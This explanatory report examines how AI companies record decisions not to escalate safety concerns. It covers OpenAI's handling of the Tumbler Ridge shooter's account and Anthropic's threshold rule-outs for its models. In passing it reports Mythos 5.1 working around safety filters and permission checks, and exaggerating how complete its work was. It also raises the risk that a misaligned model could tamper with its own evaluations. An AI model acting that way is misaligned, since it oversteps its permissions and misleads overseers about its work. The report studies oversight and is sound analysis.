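# Recording the reasons when an AI safety concern is not escalated

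## What is a decision not to escalate, and who makes it?

A decision not to escalate, also called a negative determination, is a judgment that a safety concern, once somebody has looked at it, needs to go no further. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority or to an outside body, such as senior management, a regulator or the police. AI companies face this choice constantly, because testing their models for dangerous abilities, monitoring what the models do and watching for customers who may mean harm all produce alarms, some of them false. When a company escalates a concern, there is usually a report, a meeting or a phone call to show for it. When it does not, the main evidence of its thinking is the record of reasons, which is whatever somebody wrote down at the time about why the concern went no further, who decided that and on what evidence.

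An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A threshold is the level of capability, risk or evidence at which a policy or law requires action. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the tests and the developer's conclusions from them. An anomaly is unexpected model behaviour that nobody has yet explained. Misalignment means that a model is pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers did not intend, as distinct from a faulty test or a simple error.

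Decisions not to escalate come in three kinds:

- A test result is below a danger threshold. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.
- An anomaly is not misalignment, or not the dangerous sort. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and the company concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.
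- A user or an event does not meet the bar for telling an outside body. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decided not to call the police about a user who later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Whether the Mythos 5.1 workarounds count as misalignment depends on the definition. Nobody at Anthropic intended the model to get round its filters, so by the definition above its means were misaligned. Anthropic ruled out something more alarming, a model with an aim of its own. A reader who sees only "not misalignment" in a file cannot tell whether the writer was ruling out unintended means or an aim of the model's own.

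### The path of a concern

Companies differ in the details, but in outline a concern climbs through four stages, and any of them can end it.

1. Automated flag. Software scans conversations or a model's actions and marks what looks suspicious. In a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, a small, cheap model could do the first scan and trigger a closer look by a stronger model. If the stronger model finds nothing wrong, the matter can end before any person has heard of it.
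2. Reviewer. An employee reads the flagged material and compares it with written criteria. The reviewer can close it as a false alarm, deal with it alone (by suspending an account, say, or rerunning a test) or pass it up.
3. Specialist team. People who know about biological weapons, cyberattacks, violent threats or model behaviour work out what the thing means. They can close it by explaining it, or by judging it too minor to trouble anyone else.
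4. Committee or executive. Someone who can commit the company decides whether to delay a release, add safeguards or tell an outside body. A refusal here is also a decision not to escalate, though by this point several people know about the concern.

Many concerns skip the lower steps. The specialists who run an evaluation see its results first, so a threshold finding starts with them. Employees can also raise concerns outside the usual sequence. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff can go to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline, and the route from there depends on what they allege. Dedicated staff investigate alleged misconduct, and certain categories go straight to the board's Audit Committee. A complaint about a product launch or a research priority goes to the team responsible for it.

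This sorting matters for safety. The policy's example of an AI safety concern is a violation of law, regulation or company policy. An employee who thinks a launch is dangerous but can't point to a broken rule would seem to have a complaint about a business decision, and the team responsible for that decision may then be the one that closes the complaint. OpenAI promises to review every concern but decides case by case whether to give feedback to the person who raised it. It has since been introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, September 2026).

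A concern that starts at the lowest stage reaches the committee only if every stage along the way passes it on. Suppose that the software, the reviewer and the specialists each pass on nine in ten of the concerns that should be escalated, and that their errors are independent. About 73 in 100 of those concerns then reach the committee (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The other 27 are missed cases, concerns that one of the stages closed when it should have escalated them. The committee can find out about them only by going back through the closed files.

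### Who has the last word

The major developers have published frameworks for the most serious risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation nonprofit METR, covers twelve companies' policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The frameworks deal mainly with findings about thresholds.

Anthropic has the clearest written chain of authority, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July. In-house experts draft a periodic report assessing the size of the risks from the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that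 oversees the company's public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already create.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews and approves threat models, which describe how a model might cause severe harm and form the basis for the company's thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group also advises on whether safeguards suffice, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a board committee can review it. These arrangements may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a model called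 Astra came close to its top threshold for cyberattacks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which does the assessments, in July; OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The 2025 framework is therefore a better guide to who has authority than to who now does the assessments.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company left approval of its response to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Outsiders cannot tell from this list which council would settle a disagreement.

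Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most frameworks leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with good practices but a sparse framework would score badly. Still, the document matters to anyone who later reviews a closed concern, because they can't check whether the right person closed it unless someone wrote down who had that authority.

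Decisions about individual users mostly fall outside these frameworks. Anthropic's scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks, and its usage policy and related work cover other concerns. An alarming conversation with one customer will rarely come near a threshold for novel weapons or automated research, even if that customer might seriously hurt people. The most elaborate procedures therefore cover a few large decisions about models. Reviewers and specialist teams handle individual cases under rules that outsiders know much less about.

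### Why a closed concern leaves so little behind

Escalating a concern creates a written record because other people have to act on it. A committee needs a memo before it can meet, and the police need a name and a reason. Someone who closes a concern doesn't have to write a report or tell anyone who wasn't involved in the decision, and can move straight on to the next file.

The companies' own rules have the same imbalance. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It faces no such deadline if it determines that the model does not. Anthropic must also commission an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that it judges to have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If it judges that the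 model falls short, it doesn't have to commission one, although the Trust can still ask for a review. OpenAI published a positive finding about its Astra model. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the company's conclusion that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, explained what the level meant and said that the model needed stronger safeguards.

Threshold findings are the best documented decisions not to escalate, because system cards and risk reports exist partly to defend them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the company's case on misalignment into eight numbered claims and includes a section on the case's limitations. An anomaly may get a paragraph in a system card, or no mention. A decision about a single user normally gets no public mention, for privacy and convenience.

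In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for the acceleration of AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the new filing with the earlier ones and noticed that it no longer said the company had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A company may therefore not announce a positive determination prominently either, and a reader may have to compare filings to see that a negative one has lapsed, even if it was well publicised.

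Some rules do require a record even when a concern comes to nothing. When an Anthropic employee reports a possible breach of the scaling policy, the company undertakes to investigate and to document both the report and its findings. The board then receives quarterly updates on such reports, "whether substantiated or not". This requirement covers only alleged breaches of that one policy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for a broader rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. Developers would then have to document their safety reasoning even when nothing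 seemed wrong. OpenAI presents this as an aim, and it concerns training runs, not the flags that a reviewer handles each day.

### Three readers of one note

The obvious remedy is to make people write their reasons down. The difficulty lies in who reads them afterwards.

Suppose a reviewer closes a flagged conversation with this note: "Disturbing, but no named target and no date. Does not meet the bar for referral." The note gives the test the reviewer applied and the facts the reviewer thought decisive, so an auditor can check both against the conversation and other closed cases. AI companies now have such auditors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from within. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed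 its own main procedures.

If the user later hurts someone, the victim's family may sue. Their lawyer may obtain the same note in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. The lawyer would see it as proof that the company saw the conversation, found it disturbing and did nothing more. The company may claim privilege, a legal rule that protects certain documents from discovery, but a reviewer's ordinary working note is unlikely to qualify.

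By then everyone reading the note knows about the attack. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The word "disturbing" now looks like the most important part of the note and "no named target" looks like an excuse, although the reviewer may have closed hundreds of similar conversations that led to nothing. Judges, journalists and auditors are all prone to this bias. Reviewers can foresee being judged this way when they write the note, and one way to protect themselves is to write only "reviewed, no action". This gives a lawyer less to quote, but it also means an auditor can't check the reasons for the decision.

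## What is known of OpenAI's decision not to call the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

In June 2025, OpenAI staff had to decide what to do about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. An automated system had flagged the account. The main source for what followed is The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter. About a dozen employees debated the case. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

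OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the outline of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policies but did not refer it because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referral.

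After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She went on to kill five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, then killed herself. At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting.

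The Journal's report made the June debate public later that month, and Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting. In March Solomon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

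### What the threshold required

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary's letter also uses "credible and imminent", but applies the words to planning, which is narrower than risk because a person can be dangerous without having described a plan. Global News quotes the company as saying "credible or imminent planning", and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as saying "credible or imminent plan". OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, contains the published rule closest in time. It allowed a referral when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", and did not mention credibility.

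A reviewer who believes a threat but sees no sign that violence is close should refer it to the police if the threat has to be only credible or imminent, but not if it has to be both. O'Leary's letter is the best evidence that it had to be both, since it is the company's own signed account and the spokeswoman's wording agrees with it. But all these versions of the rule date from after the decision, and the reviewers may have been working from different wording.

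OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. After a first human review, cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI still tells the police only about an "imminent and credible risk", so the main change is that a user can reveal less before reviewers conclude that such a risk exists.

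O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. This is a significant concession, but the people making it already knew about the shooting, and nobody can now test how a reviewer without that knowledge would have decided.

O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by early February, a second review of recently banned accounts might have identified this one in time to call the police. O'Leary did not mention any such review. Solomon asked for one in March.

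### What the two sides dispute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account, had people review it, banned it and did not refer it to the police. The dispute is over what the reviewers concluded and whether anyone overruled them, and if so, who and why. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports both the plaintiffs' version and the reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

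| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers conclude? | The Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. | The company did not identify credible and imminent planning. |
| Who made the decision? | The global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane and responsible for public relations, overruled the investigators. Altman ratified the decision. | Lehane was not involved in the decision. The investigators do not report to him; they and the legal department report to Kwon. |
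| What was the motive? | Executives put the company's public image first. | Political and public relations factors played no part. |

The two answers to the first question can both be true. A team could find a threat credible and recommend calling the police, while its superiors, applying a test that required the threat to be both credible and imminent, ruled that it was not imminent. The Journal's sources support part of the plaintiffs' version because they also describe employees who wanted to alert the police, but they do not show that the whole investigations team formally recommended it. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the authorities.

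The allegation about Lehane has less evidence behind it. One of the September complaints makes it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but does not know firsthand. Kwon's denial is specific, and Kwon is in a position to know as head of the teams involved, but also speaks for the defendant. Bond's report does not identify who made the decision. British Columbia's own lawsuit alleges only that company leadership refused the review team's advice, so that claim could succeed even if Lehane was not involved.

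### The lawsuits so far

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. British Columbia announced its own suit there on 21 September, alleging negligence. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the company had refused the province's request for the shooter's conversations.

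OpenAI has tried two ways of ending the California cases. In September it argued that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California. In November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. They argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that neither of them had a duty to warn the police.

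On the question of duty, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies partly on a California case that made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A ruling on this point would not establish who made the June 2025 decision, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. If the suits survive, discovery could bring out the internal documents.

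On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives, as reported in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). To keep them secret, OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's investigation and a US law on the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley found these reasons insufficient. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

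### The chat logs are not the company's reasons

The released conversations will let outsiders judge how alarming the messages were, but they won't show which messages the reviewers read, how the reviewers interpreted them or what the leaders said in reply. If the release covers both accounts, it will also include messages that nobody at OpenAI had reviewed when it closed the case in June 2025, and some of these may be much worse than the ones staff debated. Readers will need to check the dates before they blame a reviewer for missing something.

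OpenAI's own record of the deliberation does not appear to be public. The company has given its conclusion in letters and statements, and the press accounts of the debate come from unnamed sources. The plaintiffs relied on "information and belief", which suggests that in September their lawyers did not have a document naming the decision-maker. Such a document could still be in the court file, perhaps under seal.

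There is some reason to think a record exists. A debate among a dozen people, followed by an appeal to their leaders, would normally leave emails or messages. OpenAI also has staff whose job includes recording how such cases end. Its job advert *Emergency Threat and Law Enforcement Response Specialist* lists "documenting and communicating results" among the duties of a person who assesses imminent threats. Another version, *Emergency Threat & Law Enforcement Response Specialist, Security & Investigations Legal*, places the post in the legal team, which might help the company claim legal privilege over what its holder writes. But the adverts only describe a job, so they are weak evidence of what anyone wrote down in June 2025.

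### The case for a high bar

OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. This is a serious argument, because people write to ChatGPT about violence when they are working on a novel, following the news or frightened of somebody, and very few of them will attack anyone.

Some invented numbers show how hard it is to decide whom to report. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 disturbing conversations, each from a different person, and ten of those people will later commit an attack. A rule that flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 5% of the others, would refer nine future attackers to the police along with about 500 people who would not have attacked anyone.

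Being one of those 500 could be very unpleasant. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and after his release he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. If the accusation is right, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

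Two users are also suing OpenAI, accusing it of misleading them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A company that reads more conversations to catch more attackers will give such plaintiffs a stronger case.

OpenAI previously made 15 to 30 referrals in a typical year, according to another Wall Street Journal report, which Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarised. It had hundreds of millions of users. The same report described a meeting at which staff pressed for more referrals and the legal team argued for users' privacy. In the third quarter of 2026 the company made more than 200 referrals, a pace of over 800 a year, which is more than 26 times the top of the earlier range.

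The increase is consistent with a lower threshold for referral, but more users or better detection could account for some of it. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say how many referrals it made in any earlier quarter, how many conversations were behind the referrals, or how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not said which figures it will contain. Outsiders cannot work out how selective OpenAI is without knowing how many cases its reviewers considered and closed.

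The privacy argument against calling the police is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case than in general. Much of the intrusion had already happened, because several employees had read the messages and the company had found them serious enough for a ban. A call could still have harmed a user who turned out to be harmless, since the police, unlike OpenAI, can search a home or detain someone. That risk has to be weighed against the judgment of the employees who had read the messages and wanted to call the police.

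### What a record from June 2025 could have settled

A page written at the time, by someone who took part in the decision, could have answered most of the questions now in dispute:

- Which test did the reviewers apply? The note could have quoted the rule, including whether it had "and" or "or" in it.
- Which part of the test did the case fail? "Credible but not imminent" and "probably fiction" are very different reasons for closing a file, and OpenAI's public statements fit either.
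- Who recommended a referral, who decided against it and what authority did that person have? A name and a job title would have gone a long way towards proving or disproving the allegation about Lehane.
- What had the reviewers seen? They may have read the whole history of the account or only the flagged messages. They may or may not have known the user's age and location.
- What was supposed to happen after the ban? Somebody may have had the task of looking for a new account, or nobody may have.

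Even a very good note could not show whether a call would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia claims that a single call to the RCMP could have done so. But local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI might have given them a reason to act again, or told them little they did not know.

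The note also could not show whether OpenAI had set its threshold correctly. That depends on what happened with the other users whose cases it closed, and the evidence for that is in their files. A note also contains only the reasons its writer was willing to record. If concern for the company's image influenced the decision, the person who made it would have had good reason to write only that the case fell below the threshold.

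## How do AI labs justify a finding that a model is below a danger threshold?

A lab's finding that a model is below a danger threshold is called a rule-out. Labs usually publish their reasons for these findings, whereas OpenAI has not published its deliberations about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. For a rule-out, a lab may cite a test score below a limit it set beforehand, expert opinion, a survey of its own staff, or a comparison with an earlier model it has already cleared. It may also call the result inconclusive.

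Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes two kinds of test. A model over the danger threshold should pass a rule-out evaluation, so a model that fails is probably below the threshold, and a low score can be enough for a negative finding. A pass means only that the test can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. A rule-in evaluation is harder, and a pass is a positive sign of danger. No score automatically produces a positive finding, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, on all the evidence, whether the model has crossed the threshold.

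### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

Anthropic's policy at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach when it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company working remotely. The worry was that such a model could speed up AI development faster than anyone could assess the risks. To rule this out, Anthropic had built two sets of automated research tasks. These were the main results for Opus 4.6:

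| Task | Bar | Opus 4.6 | Still below the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 100× | 190× (427× with an experimental set-up) | No |
| Forecasting, medium version (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 5.76 | No |
| Forecasting, hard version (error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 | Yes |
| Getting a weaker model to do better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | No |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× | No |
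| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions | No |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 65.83% | Yes |
| Second set: scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 | No |

Anthropic concluded that most of these tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too high for them to be informative, and said it would probably drop them. Its summary of the first set lists forecasting as the only exception, but by Anthropic's own figures the model also missed the bar on the complex compiler tests. These two misses are weak grounds for concluding that the model is below the threshold. The forecasting bar was an expert's result, which an entry-level researcher might also miss.

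The bar for the second set was meant to be conservative, so that Anthropic could be confident that a model scoring below 0.6 had not reached the threshold. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604.

The card is also inconsistent about how much the automated tests mattered. Anthropic calls the first set "load-bearing" in one passage but says in another that it did not use automated evaluations for this rule-out. The second statement fits the rest of the card better.

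On the chip-code test, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its best speed-up when Anthropic gave it an experimental scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300× speed-up, and the model exceeded 300× only with the experimental scaffold. A rule-out therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold, and a better scaffold can invalidate it even if the model stays the same.

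### Sixteen members of staff

With the tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of work on scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of the company's models, but Anthropic included other staff in this one because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate.

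Eleven people said that a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the card, it gives the result as 0 of 16.

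Anthropic deserves credit for printing the original answers, since a reader who saw only "0 of 16" would not have known that five respondents first said yes. But it describes no follow-up with the eleven who said no, and some of them may have given that answer because they misunderstood the question. It also doesn't give the wording of its messages to the five, or say how many had misread the question and how many changed their minds. An employee asked to clarify an inconvenient answer shortly before a launch may feel some pressure to withdraw it, even if nobody intends any.

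The 50% cut-off is a bigger problem. Somebody who thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would correctly answer no. Sixteen such people would produce a result of 0 of 16, even though none of them would be close to ruling out that the model was over the danger threshold.

Anthropic also did not decide in advance how many yeses in the survey would indicate that a model was over the threshold. It wrote that it would broadly expect such a model to get many yeses from most or all parts of the company. By that standard, five yeses might not have been enough even if all five respondents had stuck to their answers. The sample was small, too. If Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random, zero yeses would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about one in six of its technical staff believing that the model could do the job.

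The card's better evidence is about particular failures. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic also reviewed its engineers' use of the model and found that it had failed a "significant number" of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures bear directly on whether the model could do the whole job, unlike a vote about the next three months. The card doesn't give the number of tasks or any examples, so an outsider can't tell how basic they were.

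Wrongly ruling out AI R&D-4 would have mattered less than all this suggests. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to have a certain level of security, which it already had, and to write a report explaining how it had contained the risks from a model with misaligned goals. After Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such reports for all more capable frontier models, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective" judgments like this one. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Anthropic also acknowledged that its rule-out was "more tenuous than for any previous model", and it expected with high probability that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

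### A bar that moved

In February, Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 could substantially help a biological weapons programme run by a state with moderate resources. Here too, some of the automated tests had become too easy for the model. It was the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out threshold on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests. Anthropic put more weight on experts who probed the model for weaknesses and on uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help.

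In one trial, experts with PhD-level training used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures in their plans, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of rising capability. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered this threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, too many to cross either threshold. A later model that averaged three failures would cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic disclosed both figures and its reason for the change, so readers can judge the new threshold.

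Anthropic also compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, which it had already cleared. People using Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than people using Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 failures. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days for the task and the Opus 4.6 group had three, which could explain some or all of the difference. Comparison with a cleared model is also weak evidence because a series of small improvements can carry a lab over a threshold without any one step looking important. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing a set of creative biology questions, and declined to treat the scores as strong evidence that the model was below the threshold.

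A second trial shows how much a finding can depend on the wording of the threshold. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs worked on new biological methods, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high. Before the trial, Anthropic had registered that the results would be concerning only if there was a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants fully succeeded. The graders broadly judged no plan likely to succeed, so the doubled score did not meet the threshold. Anthropic had at least set these conditions in advance, which it had not done for the staff survey.

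Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would have liked. One reason was that restricted access to information limited its understanding of who the attackers might be and what they would need.

### "No evidence that" and "evidence that not"

A lab may conclude in a system card that a model is below a danger threshold because it looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it, or because it saw the model fail at something any dangerous model could do. The critical failures in the virus trial are evidence of the second kind. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed the model in the lower of two risk tiers for cyberattacks. It said the model was getting closer to the upper tier but that "we have yet to see novel offensive capability". This is evidence of the first kind, and its value depends on how hard Anthropic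 looked for that capability.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is over a danger threshold. It runs a test that would catch nine in ten models over the threshold and wrongly flag one in ten of the others. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is over the threshold falls to about 5%. If the test would catch only two in ten models over the threshold, the same result lowers the chance only to about 28%. The lab can truthfully write "we found no evidence that the model crosses the threshold" in both cases.

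Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, which complicated the search for evidence. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could have tampered with the results. It thought the risk was insignificant, partly because models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals and partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason depends on the reliability of the tests, which is what the company was worried about.

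A lab can make a stronger case than "no evidence of danger" by estimating how a dangerous model would have scored on a test. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.1 with CoBench, an internal test in which a model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to find the causes of real problems that its engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, which is evidence that it couldn't replace them, if the 85% estimate is about right.

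### The question changed by September

By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was using a different threshold for AI research. As Anthropic describes it, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably connected with automation. Replacing the whole research staff is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher. Because the negative findings for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 used different thresholds, we can't use the second to judge whether Anthropic was right in February to expect that models would soon cross the old one.

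Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience of using Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily work before its release. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior staff. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. The company did not quote specific examples. It also did not run the old automated tests, since recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

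Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. An index combining many benchmarks put Mythos 5.1 above the long-term trend, but other recent models of its class were about as far above it. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump with Mythos Preview in April, followed by a return to the old rate of improvement. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures from the public version of its August risk report. The company also warned that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

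The card includes a partly independent assessment from METR, which had access to the model for ten business days and received its scores on 212 benchmarks. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The card also reports METR's caveats that the model's performance in one AI training competition was consistent with an above-trend increase in some of the relevant skills, and that METR had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

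The evidence was more mixed on CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce experts in developing new biological and chemical weapons. In one exercise, teams of biologists and AI experts used the model to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and that the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely closed the expertise gap, at least in this scenario.

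Anthropic nevertheless ruled out CB-2 because of the model's weaknesses. Its June card for Mythos 5 had already cited few original ideas and poor strategic judgment. In September Anthropic added that Mythos 5.1 gave unhedged estimates and unworkable plans and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature. None of the experts who tested it rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading expert. They generally used an earlier version without the usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, so the released model may be more capable than the one the experts tested. Anthropic said that this modestly reduced its confidence.

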